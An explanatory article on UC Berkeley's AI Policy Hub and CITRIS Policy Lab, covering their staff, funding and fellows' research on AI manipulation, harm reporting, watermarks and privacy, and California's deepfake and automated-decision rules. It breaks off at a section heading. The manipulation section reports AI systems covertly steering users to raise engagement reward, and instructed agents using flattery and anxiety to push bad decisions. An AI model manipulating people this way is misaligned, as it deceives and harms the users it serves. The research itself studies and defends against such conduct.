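# UC Berkeley's AI Policy Hub and the CITRIS Policy Lab: training, research and advice on AI law

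## How the Hub and the Policy Lab were set up and run

The UC Berkeley AI Policy Hub is a fellowship programme that trained graduate students to turn research on artificial intelligence (AI) into proposals for law, regulation and industry practice. Two research centres at the University of California launched it in March 2022. Eighteen students went through it in three yearly cohorts, and the last cohort finished in spring 2025. One of the two centres, the CITRIS Policy Lab, was advising lawmakers on technology before the Hub existed. The Lab's founding director, Brandie Nonnecke, co-directed the Hub and has also worked on AI rules in posts outside the university.

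The Hub supported students, while the Lab did its own research and advised public bodies. The same few people were involved throughout, so it is easy to credit work to the wrong organization. Nonnecke was not acting for either one when she sat on a state board or when she later worked for an advocacy group.

### The host centres

CITRIS stands for Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society, and its formal name also includes the Banatao Institute. Governor Gray Davis established it in 2000 as one of four University of California institutes for science and innovation, according to *Job Opportunity*, CITRIS's 2018 advertisement for a director of the Policy Lab. It provides seed grants, staff and laboratories to researchers on the Berkeley, Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz campuses, in fields such as energy, robotics, transport and health care.

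The Policy Lab opened in 2018 because, CITRIS says, policy was playing an increasing role in technology. It worked on data privacy, the governance of online platforms, digital equity, AI, and social media's influence on democracy. The first director's job was largely administrative. The job advertisement listed 30% of it as running the Lab and a student programme called Tech for Social Good, and only 20% as helping with research, conferences and publicity. According to Karen Vo's University of California profile of Nonnecke, the Lab went on to recruit experts from the four campuses to help draft bills and take part in briefings with the California legislature and the US Congress.

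The other host, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), is part of Berkeley's School of Information. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation established it with a gift in November 2014, according to the center's 2023 annual report, *An Eye on the Future*. Much of its work has little to do with AI, such as building scenarios of how digital security may develop and training students to give free security help to non-profits and city governments. Its AI Security Initiative, which began in 2019, conducts the center's AI research and writes guidance on managing the risks of AI systems.

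That Initiative ran the Hub on CLTC's side. By the time the first fellows arrived, the Initiative's researchers were already commenting on drafts of the AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary guidance on AI risks, according to the center's *2022 Annual Report*. So the Initiative brought contacts with the people who write technical standards, while the Lab brought contacts with legislators.

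### The two directors

Nonnecke and Jessica Newman led the Hub as co-directors, one from each host.

Nonnecke came to technology policy from graphic design. According to Vo, Nonnecke was designing a website for a rural development centre at Iowa State University, which worked in the Kamuli District of Uganda, when she noticed that most people there owned a mobile phone even though most had no easy access to electricity and walked far for clean water. She then earned a doctorate in mass communications at Pennsylvania State University in 2013, with an emphasis on telecommunications policy.

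Nonnecke then took a postdoctoral post at Berkeley. There she worked with Camille Crittenden, deputy director of CITRIS at the time, and the engineer Ken Goldberg on the California Report Card, a 2014 website where residents graded the state government on matters such as health care and the cost of education. They built it with the office of Gavin Newsom, then lieutenant governor. The site also showed residents' suggestions to other residents to see whether they agreed. Nonnecke realised only later that this was a recommender system, the kind of software that decides what people see on social media, and this drew her towards the regulation of online platforms. She became the Policy Lab's first director in late 2018.

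She was also an associate research professor at Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy and co-directed the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology. She co-chaired a working group on the university's own use of AI, which published its recommendations in October 2021. Vo counts her role in that group among the Lab's most prominent activities, which shows that even friendly accounts don't clearly separate her work for the Lab from her work for other institutions.

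Newman directed the AI Security Initiative. Her research compared national AI strategies and looked for ways to hold organisations to account for the AI they build or use, according to the profile *Jessica Newman* from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

### A year in the fellowship

The Hub took six Berkeley graduate students a year. The hosts had promised an interdisciplinary programme when they announced it, and CITRIS quoted Nonnecke at the launch on the need to include diverse perspectives. But ten of the eighteen fellows came from one department, Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS), and fifteen were doctoral students. The second cohort was almost entirely EECS. The third was the broadest, with a law student and a doctoral student in social welfare.

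| Cohort | Fellows, by department | Symposium |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | EECS: Micah Carroll, Angela Jin. School of Information: Zoe Kahn, Cedric Whitney. Statistics: Alexander Asemota. Public policy: Zhouyan Liu | 20 April 2023, online |
| 2023–24 | EECS: Marwa Abdulhai, Jessica Dai, Ritwik Gupta, Christian Ikeokwu, Guru Vamsi Policharla. School of Information: Janiya Peters | 2024 |
| 2024–25 | EECS: Syomantak Chaudhuri, Jaiden Fairoze, Ezinne Nwankwo. Public policy: Mengyu Han. Law: Audrey Mitchell. Social welfare: Laura Pathak | 22 April 2025, at Berkeley |

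Each fellow spent a year on one specialised topic. According to CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub announces its inaugural cohort*, the work was meant to end in policy recommendations. A fellow therefore needed both a research question and somebody in government or industry who could use the answer. Jin, a computer scientist, studied how defence lawyers might test the software that prosecutors rely on as evidence. In *AI Policy Hub welcomes second cohort of graduate fellows*, CITRIS described the fellows' work as translating scientific research into governance frameworks, meaning rules and procedures for controlling how people develop and use AI.

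Faculty and staff mentored the fellows through the year, and eleven Berkeley professors advised the eighteen students over the life of the programme. The project summary on the funder's website also lists hands-on training sessions, meetings with outside experts and introductions to policymakers. It describes what the programme offered, not how many officials each fellow met or whether anything came of the meetings.

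The Hub could also draw on other parts of the campus. In *Berkeley AI Policy Symposium Showcases Next-Gen Research on Effective AI Governance*, the CITRIS Policy Lab says its collaborators include the law and technology centre, the public policy school, the College of Engineering and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a research group on AI safety.

Each year ended with a public symposium where the fellows presented their findings. Nonnecke and Newman moderated the first, in April 2023, according to CITRIS. Goldberg was one of the keynote speakers in 2024, according to *Shaping Technology Policy*, part of CITRIS's annual report. Policymakers, technologists and academics came to Berkeley for the 2025 symposium, where Gideon Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of *Wired*, gave the keynote.

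Lichfield was a "UC Berkeley Tech Policy Fellow", a position separate from the Hub's fellowship. The Tech Policy fellowship is a one-year, non-residential programme for early- or mid-career professionals. Berkeley also has an eight-month executive fellowship in technology policy for established leaders. The CITRIS Policy Lab's *UC Berkeley Tech Policy* lists all three programmes, of which only the Hub was for the university's own graduate students.

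### Who paid for it

The Hub's known funder is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems, which it regards as a possible threat to humanity. The institute is best known for a March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

The Institute's grant page for the Hub, *University of California at Berkeley* (2023), lists $600,000 as the "amount recommended". The Institute published the page on 19 October 2023, but its support began earlier. CLTC thanked the Institute for joining its supporters in 2022, and CITRIS says the Institute backed the launch itself. The Institute has a second grant page for the Hub under the same title. It may describe the same award or a separate one, so $600,000 may not be everything the Hub received.

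Newman also had a personal connection to the Future of Life Institute. An old, undated profile on the OECD's AI policy website, *Jessica Cussins*, lists her as leader of the AI Security Initiative and as an AI policy specialist with the Institute. It is unclear whether she still held the Institute post when it made its grant.

The choice of fellows suggests that the funding did not strongly steer the research. A programme built around the Institute's main concern would probably not have given places to people working on social services, courtroom procedure and Chinese surveillance policy. The hosts did later adopt some of the funder's vocabulary. CITRIS wrote of "safe and beneficial AI" at the launch, but its retrospective of March 2026 opens with "potentially catastrophic risks".

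### Changes since 2025

Within about a year of the third symposium, both directors' jobs had changed hands or were about to. In June 2025 Publishers Weekly reported that Nonnecke had recently left the Policy Lab to become senior director of policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan non-profit that works on technology governance. Her new employer's staff profile, *Brandie Nonnecke*, describes her posts at the Lab, the law and technology centre and the public policy school as former. She had joined the board of California's privacy agency earlier in 2025, while still at Berkeley.

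UC Berkeley advertised for a new head of CLTC's AI Security Initiative in early 2026, with a first review of applications on 17 March. The university's *Program Director, AI Security Initiative* lists the job's duties and the share of time for each, and the Hub is not among them. Nada Madkour now gives her title as director of the Initiative.

The Policy Lab changed its name around the time Nonnecke left. CITRIS still used "Policy Lab" in headlines in March 2025, but by August it was inviting people to "CITRIS Tech Policy" events. The mission stayed much the same. Crittenden, by then executive director of CITRIS, also became the lab's director. In October 2026, CITRIS called for nominations for a faculty director.

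CITRIS's March 2026 retrospective, *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub*, counts three cohorts and eighteen fellows and describes them in the past tense. Neither the retrospective nor CITRIS's *Policy* news listing, which runs from January 2025 to late October 2026, mentions a fourth cohort or announces that the Hub has closed. The Hub's hosts were still working together in October 2026, when they invited Berkeley staff and students to a joint session on dealing with state and federal government.

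Judging by the same listing, CITRIS has put its teaching effort into other programs instead. In October 2025 it began a graduate short course in technology policy, open to all four campuses, which ended with a day of meetings in Sacramento the following February. It advertised another graduate course in July 2026. It also began sending students to work for the state.

### Placements in state departments

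The CITRIS Responsible Technology Fellows programme places students in the California Department of Technology and other state agencies. Undergraduate and graduate students from any of the four CITRIS campuses may apply. For the first round, CITRIS offered $25 an hour for about ten hours a week from January to May 2026, or roughly $5,000 in all (*Apply now*). Most of the work was remote, with two meetings in Sacramento. Department of Technology staff interviewed the candidates.

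The state budget funded the scheme. In *Governor Newsom launches new initiatives to partner with tech policy experts* (2025), the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as a way to build a supply of people who can lead the responsible use of AI in government. The office also announced a parallel scheme with Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. Students worked on data services, cybersecurity, responsible AI and digital identity systems, and took workshops in leadership, communication and project management. They presented their work in Sacramento on 21 May 2026, as CITRIS reported in *Shaping California's Digital Future*.

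Both programmes train students for public-interest work on technology. A Hub fellow had a year, a research topic and faculty advisers, and could reach conclusions that no agency had asked for, but a policymaker still had to read the work and act on it. A state fellow skips that step because the agency is already the client, but gives up some independence. The student joins a project that the department has chosen and works on it for a few hours a week under a departmental mentor. The placements are also mostly about how government uses technology, whereas much of the Hub's research was about what government should require of others.

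Neither model has had secure funding. The Hub relied on a private donor, and after the first round of placements Crittenden said that CITRIS hoped to find additional support to keep the state programme growing. Applications for a second round, for 2026–27, opened on 28 October 2026.

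## What the Hub's fellows researched

The fellows' subjects ranged from cryptography to social work. In the examples below, the third cohort's topics are those the CITRIS Policy Lab listed after the April 2025 symposium.

| Cohort | Fellow | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Micah Carroll | Manipulation of people by AI systems |
| 2022–23 | Angela Jin | How defence lawyers can test software used as evidence |
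| 2023–24 | Jessica Dai | Finding patterns of harm in individual reports |
| 2024–25 | Syomantak Chaudhuri | Letting users set their own level of data privacy |
| 2024–25 | Jaiden Fairoze | Cryptographic methods for verifying provenance |
| 2024–25 | Mengyu Han | Sourcing AI incidents as evidence for policy |
| 2024–25 | Audrey Mitchell | Safeguards for AI in legal proceedings |
| 2024–25 | Ezinne Nwankwo | Responsible use of data-driven tools in social services |
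| 2024–25 | Laura Pathak | Involving stakeholders in the development and use of AI |

Carroll, Dai, Fairoze and Chaudhuri each described their work in long technical papers with co-authors. Dai thanks the Hub for funding, and Chaudhuri acknowledges its support in a 2025 paper. Carroll's paper on manipulation and Fairoze's on text watermarks do not credit the Hub, so they are work by fellows but not strictly Hub research.

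### Manipulation by AI systems

Intent matters in much of the law on manipulation. US regulators have to show it to prove market manipulation, for instance, though British ones do not. An AI system can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it, either by imitating manipulative text or because its training rewards it for holding people's attention. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, asked how anyone could recognise this. They ran no experiment. They reviewed earlier definitions, mostly of manipulation between humans, and drew out four criteria:

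- **Incentive.** Changing people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences would raise the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent.** The system acts as if it were planning around the effect on its objective, and does so reliably. Carroll and colleagues do not mean that it has a mind, and they hold its designers responsible either way.
- **Covertness.** People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
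- **Harm.** People end up worse off than they would have been without the system's action.

One of their examples is a video recommender that steers viewers into a long series because its training rewards engagement. After several episodes, viewers keep watching because of the time they have already put in, not because they enjoy it.

The incentive here is easy to find because the recommendation changes the viewer's state of mind, which raises watch time and therefore the reward. To look for intent, researchers could alter the set-up so that long series no longer raised watch time. If the system then stopped recommending them, it was probably using them as a means of raising watch time. The influence is fairly covert, since viewers know that software picks the videos but not that it favours ones they will find hard to abandon. Harm is difficult to establish because it depends on what the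 viewer would have done otherwise. The alternative could be a random feed, a feed with the newest videos first, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all.

Carroll and colleagues did not settle on a definition of manipulation. They thought covertness was probably essential, since influence that people know about and accept is persuasion. They had doubts about the other three. A system may have an incentive but never act on it. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition without it would count accidental influence as manipulation. And any judgement of harm to someone's beliefs or preferences soon becomes political. Some researchers avoid judging harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include software that puts maths exercises in the best order for learning, which is useful only because it changes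 what students think.

Carroll and colleagues made modest recommendations: make audits easier, reduce the incentives to build manipulative systems, help users understand the systems, and take precautions before the measurement problems are solved. Auditing was the practical obstacle because platforms kept their recommenders secret. Even Twitter, which had published parts of its algorithm, held back the model weights an auditor would need. They also suggested asking people how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and factoring the answers into what the platform recommends.

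*Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025), a later paper on chatbots, reports that AI agents used flattery, anxiety and reassurance when researchers told them to lead users towards bad decisions. Agents that planned their approach scored lower on measures of manipulation, yet the simulated users complied with them more often. This supports the emphasis on covertness. The study provides little evidence about unintended manipulation, because the researchers had ordered the behaviour. Simulated users also may not react as people do.

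### Finding patterns in individual reports

Someone who is refused a mortgage cannot tell whether the lender treats similar applicants the same way. Developers and outside auditors can look for discrimination, but they have to decide which groups to check, and the people affected are not involved. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a database for each system where people could report bad experiences, with a statistical test that runs as the reports come in.

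The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the system. Before the test, whoever runs the database chooses a multiple, β. If a group makes up 5% of loan applicants and β is 2, the test checks whether the group accounts for more than 10% of the reports.

Dai and colleagues tried several versions of the test, and the one they favoured works like a bet. For each group, the analyst starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on every new report that the group's share is above the limit. In the 10% example, with a betting weight of 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.45 and any other report multiplies it by 0.95. If the group's true share is exactly 10%, the gains and losses cancel out on average. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the true share is higher. (The real method adjusts the betting weight as it goes.)

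With 29 groups and a 10% tolerance for false alarms, the alarm goes off at $290. A group within the limit has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching that sum, so the chance of even one false alarm across the 29 groups is at most 10%. The analyst can check after every report without weakening this guarantee.

Dai and colleagues first ran the test on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They fed in the 2021 reports in the order they arrived. With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Researchers later confirmed that young men were the group at most risk. Hindsight helped somewhat, because Dai and colleagues already knew to look at myocarditis.

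The second dataset covered about 183,000 applicants to three of the largest US mortgage lenders in 2019. Journalists at The Markup had already found racial disparities in that year's loan approvals after accounting for applicants' finances. Nobody had collected complaints, so Dai and colleagues simulated them. In one simulation, the applicants with the healthiest finances were the most likely to report a refusal, while in another they were the least likely.

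With β at 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 638 reports in the first simulation and 403 in the second. In both, the first group it flagged had faced about 1.7 times the average risk of being refused despite healthy finances. Raising β to 1.8 increased the number of reports needed in the first simulation to more than 16,000. Dai and colleagues therefore advise starting with a low β and raising it later, which the method allows. They also tried a quicker test with weaker guarantees. In one setting, the first group it flagged faced a risk only 5% above average.

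The main weakness is that some groups are more likely than others to report a harmful incident. Suppose a group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per incident as the population does on average. If its share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, its true risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. But the 1.25 must come from outside the database, which records only people who reported. The false-alarm guarantee covers a group's share of reports, so a finding about harm also requires this outside knowledge.

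*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) develops the same idea, using individual reports to discover harms and aggregating the reports to make them usable. Existing AI incident databases mostly catalogue separate events, such as the New Orleans police's use of banned facial-recognition software, and a list of such events cannot show how often one system harms a particular group.

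### Watermarks that anyone can check

A text watermark is a hidden pattern that shows which AI model wrote a passage. Earlier schemes with strong guarantees used the same secret key to embed and detect the pattern, so only the model's owner could check a text. A patient would have to give the owner a confidential medical summary to learn whether AI had written it. A company facing a court case over its model's output would test the evidence itself. Publishing the key would not help, because anyone could then forge the watermark.

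Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, used a digital signature instead. The company signs with a secret key and publishes a second key that can only check signatures. They first posted the paper about a year before Fairoze joined the Hub. Their method hides the signature in the model's choice of words:

1. The model writes a short opening passage as usual.
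2. Software reduces the passage to a short code, called a hash, and signs it with the secret key. It then scrambles the signature so that its bits look random.
3. The model writes the next block of text, for example 16 characters. The software hashes this block to a 0 or a 1. If the result matches the next bit of the signature, the block stays. If not, the model tries again.
4. The model repeats this until the text contains the whole signature.

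To check a text, a reader's software hashes the opening passage, works out the bit in each later block and reassembles the signature. It then uses the public key to test whether the signature belongs to that passage. The reader can do this without access to the model and without sending the text to anyone.

A predictable word can put a wrong bit in the signature. After "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", for example, the next word is almost certain to be "Rex", even if "Rex" produces the wrong bit. Fairoze and colleagues added an error-correcting code so the checker can recover the signature despite a few wrong bits.

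The signature took up 328 bits, or 360 with error correction, and hiding it required at least 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which rules out most emails and social media posts. It also takes extra computing, because the model throws away many of the characters it generates. By the paper's formula, it has to generate about 10,500 characters on average to place 328 bits in 16-character blocks. The watermark did not seem to make the writing worse. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo graded the output of a small 2023 model and gave similar scores with and without the watermark.

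The watermark is easy to remove because the hash of each block also depends on the blocks before it, so changing one word can scramble much of the signature that follows. The method guarantees detection only if an unbroken stretch about twice the length of a full signed passage survives. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes this as the first publicly detectable scheme and states a similar limit. A positive result is therefore strong evidence that the model wrote some passage in the document, though a person may have added the rest, but a negative result is almost no evidence about whether the model was used.

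Fairoze worked on the same problem for images during an internship at Google DeepMind. Signed metadata, the approach behind the industry standard C2PA, is hard to forge but easy to lose when someone uploads or copies a picture. Ordinary image watermarks survive uploading and copying, but their owners have to keep the detector secret. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. The design makes a compact numerical summary of the picture, signs it, and hides the summary and signature in the image. A checker verifies the signature and then compares the hidden summary with a new one made from the image.

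They proved that this would work if the summaries were reliable enough, but found that the summaries were not, because an attacker could alter an unrelated picture until the software gave it a matching summary. Better-performing image models resisted these attacks somewhat more, so the problem may ease as models improve.

It remained open in October 2026, when *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) described the second design as possible in principle but intractable in practice. Other methods lack the cryptographic guarantee. One trains separate neural networks to embed and detect the watermark. Another switches at random between several keys, so a genuine text matches one key, while a forgery pieced together from many genuine texts tends to match several.

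### Privacy levels that people choose

Differential privacy requires a published statistic to be almost equally likely whatever any one person's data are. Apple, Google and the US Census Bureau have all used it. Software usually achieves it by adding random noise, and most research assumes that everyone gets the same protection. In *Mean Estimation Under Heterogeneous Privacy Demands*, Chaudhuri, Miagkov and Courtade (2023) let each person choose their own level of privacy. Like the text watermark, this work first appeared before the fellowship began.

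Each user *i* picks a number, εᵢ (epsilon). The method M then has to satisfy this condition for every set of possible results S:

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^εᵢ × P(M(x′) ∈ S)

Here x is the dataset, and x′ is the same dataset with only user *i*'s entry changed. A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, changing that entry can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. At 0.5 the limit is about 65%, and an infinite ε gives no protection.

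Suppose each user has a number between −0.5 and 0.5, and a service wants the average. A thousand cautious users ask for ε = 0.1, and a thousand relaxed users would accept 0.5 or more. The method of Chaudhuri and colleagues adds up the cautious users' levels (100) and the squares of those levels (10). It then computes (10 + 8) ÷ 100 = 0.18, where the 8 comes from the variance of the noise. Every relaxed user gets ε = 0.18, including those who don't care about privacy.

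This extra privacy does not reduce accuracy. At 0.18, each relaxed user counts 1.8 times as much as a cautious one, and the worst-case mean squared error is about 0.00016. If the service used the full 0.5 and weighted people in proportion, relaxed users would count five times as much and the error would rise to about 0.00019. The service could add less noise, but the error would still be higher because the average would depend too heavily on half the users. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that no other method could do better by more than a constant factor.

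The 2023 result applies only to the average of one bounded number per person, and the strictest users reduce its accuracy. If all of 1,000 users choose ε = 0.1, the worst-case error is 0.00045, compared with 0.00025 without privacy protection. Users also have to trust the service with their real data, because the protection applies only to what it publishes. The CITRIS Policy Lab made a broader claim in its summary of Chaudhuri's symposium talk, which said people could set their own privacy levels "without compromising model reliability".

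The 2023 method also assumes that people's privacy choices reveal nothing about their data. In *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand*, Chaudhuri and Courtade (2025) showed that private information can leak when this assumption is false. For example, a service might collect body weights from a population in which only very heavy or very light people ask for strict privacy. The usual definition of privacy compares the real dataset with one in which a very heavy person has an average weight but still asks for strict privacy. Nobody like that exists in this population, so the guarantee relies on the wrong comparison. The published result can still reveal who asked for strict privacy, and therefore who is very heavy or very light.

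Their replacement standard compares the dataset with and without the person, removing the person's privacy demand along with their data. Chaudhuri and Courtade found methods that meet this standard without knowing how data and privacy demands are related. One is an older technique that includes data less often from users with stricter demands. They tested their methods on synthetic data from a language model and called the work a beginning.

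### Use in policy

In March 2026 CITRIS wrote that the fellows had helped to "embed technical defense into national policy". It did not name a fellow, a policy or a government agency. Of these four projects, Fairoze's work on provenance fits that description best, but it would be a weak basis for national rules. Fairoze and colleagues say that the text watermark suits only long documents that nobody is trying to disguise, and that the image watermark is not yet practical.

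Dai's project is the closest to existing legislation, which predates it. Dai and colleagues cite the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which has provisions on individual reports of harm, and a 2023 order by President Biden, since repealed, that required the US health department to set up a central record of harmful incidents. They contributed a way to analyse the reports that such rules would produce.

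## Brandie Nonnecke on California's deepfake and automated-decision rules

In 2019, as director of the Policy Lab, Nonnecke criticised a new California law against election deepfakes, which are realistic but false recordings or images, usually made with AI. In 2025, after leaving Berkeley, she sat on the state's privacy board and voted for regulations on software that makes decisions about people.

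### The ban on election deepfakes

Governor Newsom signed the deepfake law, AB 730, on 3 October 2019. It prohibited people from distributing deceptive images or recordings of a candidate within 60 days of an election if they acted with "actual malice" and intended to damage the candidate's reputation or deceive voters. In US law, actual malice means knowing that the material is false or recklessly ignoring that possibility.

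According to Metwally in *Manipulated Media*, the law treated an image or recording as deceptive if it would give a reasonable person a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" from the original. The law exempted satire and parody, clips that disclosed the manipulation, and news organisations that told their audience the material might not be authentic. Candidates could sue to stop distribution and claim damages, but there were no criminal penalties, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Political 'deepfake' videos banned in California before elections* (2019).

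The test depended on how an edit changed the viewer's understanding, so it could cover clips made without AI. In May 2019, for example, a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spread widely after someone slowed it down to make her seem drunk. According to *Researchers Into 'Deepfakes' Highlight Failings of New California Legislation* in the East Bay Express, people soon detected the trick, but the video had already done damage.

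### Nonnecke's four objections

Nonnecke made four objections to AB 730 in *Wired* in 2019: the 60-day window was too short, the law exempted platforms, malice was too hard to prove, and the remedies were too weak. The Pelosi video, though older than the law, is a good test of these objections.

The Pelosi video would have fallen outside AB 730's two-month window because it spread about ten months before her next election, California's primary in March 2020. A false clip can shape a candidate's reputation long before the window opens, but the law did not cover clips spread that early.

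If the video had appeared inside the window, Pelosi would have needed to find someone to sue and then prove malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Someone who shared the clip because they believed it would not have acted with malice. The requirement protects people who make honest mistakes, but it also means the law does not cover much of a deepfake's spread, because people who are fooled help pass it on to voters.

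A successful lawsuit might also have come too late. Damages could compensate the candidate without correcting the impression that the deepfake had made on voters. The East Bay Express lists among the law's flaws that a deepfake could stay online until someone proved malice, and that there was no adequate way to alert people who had already seen it. Crittenden told the newspaper that removing the original post still leaves copies in circulation.

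AB 730 required nothing of the platforms, the only companies able to act on all copies of a deepfake at once. According to CITRIS's *California's Anti-Deepfake Law*, Nonnecke thinks the law leaves too many loopholes for malicious actors and puts too little responsibility on platforms. She told the East Bay Express that the law was admirable but only "a baby step".

Facebook's voluntary ban on deepfakes, announced in January 2020, also had gaps. It excluded clips that changed the order of a speaker's words and did not appear to cover the Pelosi video. Crittenden pointed out that such crude edits don't require a programmer, so there could be more of them.

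Nonnecke also worried that once people know convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as a deepfake. She called this the biggest danger. A law on removing false clips cannot solve it, because voters would also need a reliable way to confirm that a clip is real.

### Free speech and Section 230

Nonnecke thought AB 730 was too weak, but others thought it restricted too much speech. The American Civil Liberties Union's California advocacy centre asked Newsom to veto the bill, according to CEB's *On the Frontier of the 2020 Election Season, California Legislates Deepfakes* (2019). A lawyer for the California News Publishers Association called it ineffective and unconstitutional. She argued that it restricted speech based on content, which US courts allow only if the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling public interest.

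In *California's "Deepfake" Bill is a Bad Omen*, the Institute for Free Speech warned that if checking every political advertisement cost too much, broadcasters might refuse all advertisements about candidates to avoid being sued.

Nonnecke thought the free speech concern was legitimate, but that opponents should better understand the difference between deceptive content and satire. A court can usually tell the two apart because it has time and hears from both sides, whereas a platform would have to do so quickly for enormous numbers of posts. If the law punished platforms for leaving up deepfakes but not for removing satire, they would be safer removing both.

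The Reason Foundation's *California can protect against defamatory deepfakes without chilling speech* makes this argument against SB 1142, a later California bill that would give platforms 48 hours to take down certain digital replicas of people. The bill exempts satire and parody, but the foundation expects cautious platforms to remove them anyway. The objection applies more strongly to the platform duties Nonnecke wanted than to AB 730, which left the decision to a judge.

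Federal law was a bigger obstacle. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and it overrides conflicting state laws. So California could not have closed the platform loophole just by deleting AB 730's exemption, and the East Bay Express noted at the time that only Congress could close it.

In 2024 California lawmakers tried to fix two of the weaknesses that Nonnecke identified, but a federal court struck down both of the laws they passed. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label deceptive election material. The court struck it down in 2025, finding, according to the Reason Foundation, that Section 230 did not let the state make platforms liable for failing to block or remove deepfakes that users had posted. AB 2839 extended the period covered before an election to 120 days, and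 the court struck it down on free-speech grounds.

AB 730 was due to expire at the start of 2023, but the legislature extended it to 1 January 2027. By September 2025, 28 states had laws on deepfakes in political communications, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. More than half of those states limited the rules to a set period before an election, as AB 730 did.

### The privacy board's draft

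In the second case, Nonnecke gained a vote on the rules when Robert Rivas, the speaker of the California State Assembly, appointed her to the five-member board of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), as CITRIS announced in *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*. The agency was already writing rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), along with rules on cybersecurity audits and on risk assessments, in which companies weigh the dangers of using personal data.

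California's consumer privacy law required the California Privacy Protection Agency to give people rights over automated decision-making technology (ADMT), including a right to opt out, but did not define the term. The agency's November 2024 draft covered software that replaced human decisions or "substantially facilitated" them. The draft would therefore have covered an employer who relied heavily on a computer's score when choosing whom to hire, even if a manager made the final choice.

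The agency received 630 submissions totalling more than 1,600 pages. About 430 came from a letter-writing campaign in support of the draft and about 165 from industry. Only 13 came from civil society organisations, though one represented 56 labour, consumer and civil liberties groups.

The board made its main cuts on 4 April 2025, when Nonnecke was absent. The meeting transcript lists four members present (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025), and they settled the direction of the new text.

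Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had helped write the 2020 version of the privacy law, opposed the draft most strongly. He argued that it regulated AI "through the back door of privacy" and would lead to years of lawsuits. He also thought it would help people who wanted federal law to override California's. He said other parts of the state government were already working on AI and mentioned a task force set up by the governor in which Nonnecke had taken part.

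Jennifer Urban, the board's chair and a Berkeley law professor, replied that the law required the agency to write rules on these subjects. She and the agency's lawyers argued that the agency had the authority to adopt the draft and that the board had to decide how much of that authority to use.

### What counts as human involvement

Civil society groups wanted the rules to cover any software that assists a human decision, which is how California defines automated systems used by the state government. Many businesses wanted them to cover only decisions made without any human oversight. Mactaggart said that he and the others who wrote the privacy law had left out the word "solely", which appears in the equivalent European rule, because it would have created a huge loophole.

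Urban illustrated the loophole with a doctor at a health insurer who approved 60,000 claim denials in a month. Software prepared the denials in batches, and the doctor ticked a box. In a month of 20 eight-hour days, that would leave less than ten seconds per claim. Under a "solely automated" definition, the doctor's tick could have been enough to avoid the rules.

The board chose a definition based on European and Colorado law. A human reviewer takes the software outside the ADMT rules, but only if the reviewer meets three conditions in the final text:

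- The reviewer knows how to interpret and use the software's output.
- The reviewer analyses that output and any other information relevant to the decision.
- The reviewer has the authority to change the decision.

Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, told the board that a qualified reviewer "gets you out of this entire regulatory scheme". This was a larger concession than an exemption from the opt-out, because the company would not have to tell people about the software either.

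### What else the board cut

The board also narrowed the list of "significant decisions" the rules would cover, removing insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services. It dropped the words "access to" because Mactaggart feared that a person who was not shown a hospital's advertisement could claim to have been denied access to the hospital.

The most contested cut was a right in the draft to opt out when a company profiled people to target its own advertisements. Consumer groups supported this right, while small businesses said it would make it harder to reach their own customers. The four members agreed to remove it. Californians kept their existing right to stop companies from selling or sharing their data, which covers much of the advertising that follows people from one website to another.

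Decisions about work were harder to settle. One company had told the agency it made 660 million work assignments in California in a year, and Mactaggart argued that those assignments could not each be a significant decision. Urban was more concerned about gig workers who lose access to a platform without notice or explanation. The board asked staff to look at treating employees and gig workers differently.

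The main changes between the November 2024 draft and the final rules were these:

| | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Replaces or substantially facilitates human decisions | Replaces or substantially replaces human decisions |
| Uses covered by ADMT rules | Significant decisions, extensive profiling and some training of software | Significant decisions only |
| Human involvement | Software could be covered even when a person made the final decision | A qualified reviewer takes it outside the ADMT rules |
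| Opt-outs | For all covered uses, with exceptions | For significant decisions, with exceptions |
| Deadlines | No separate grace period for ADMT; two years for the first audits | 1 January 2027 for ADMT; first audit reports from April 2028 to April 2030, depending on revenue |

### A rejected job applicant

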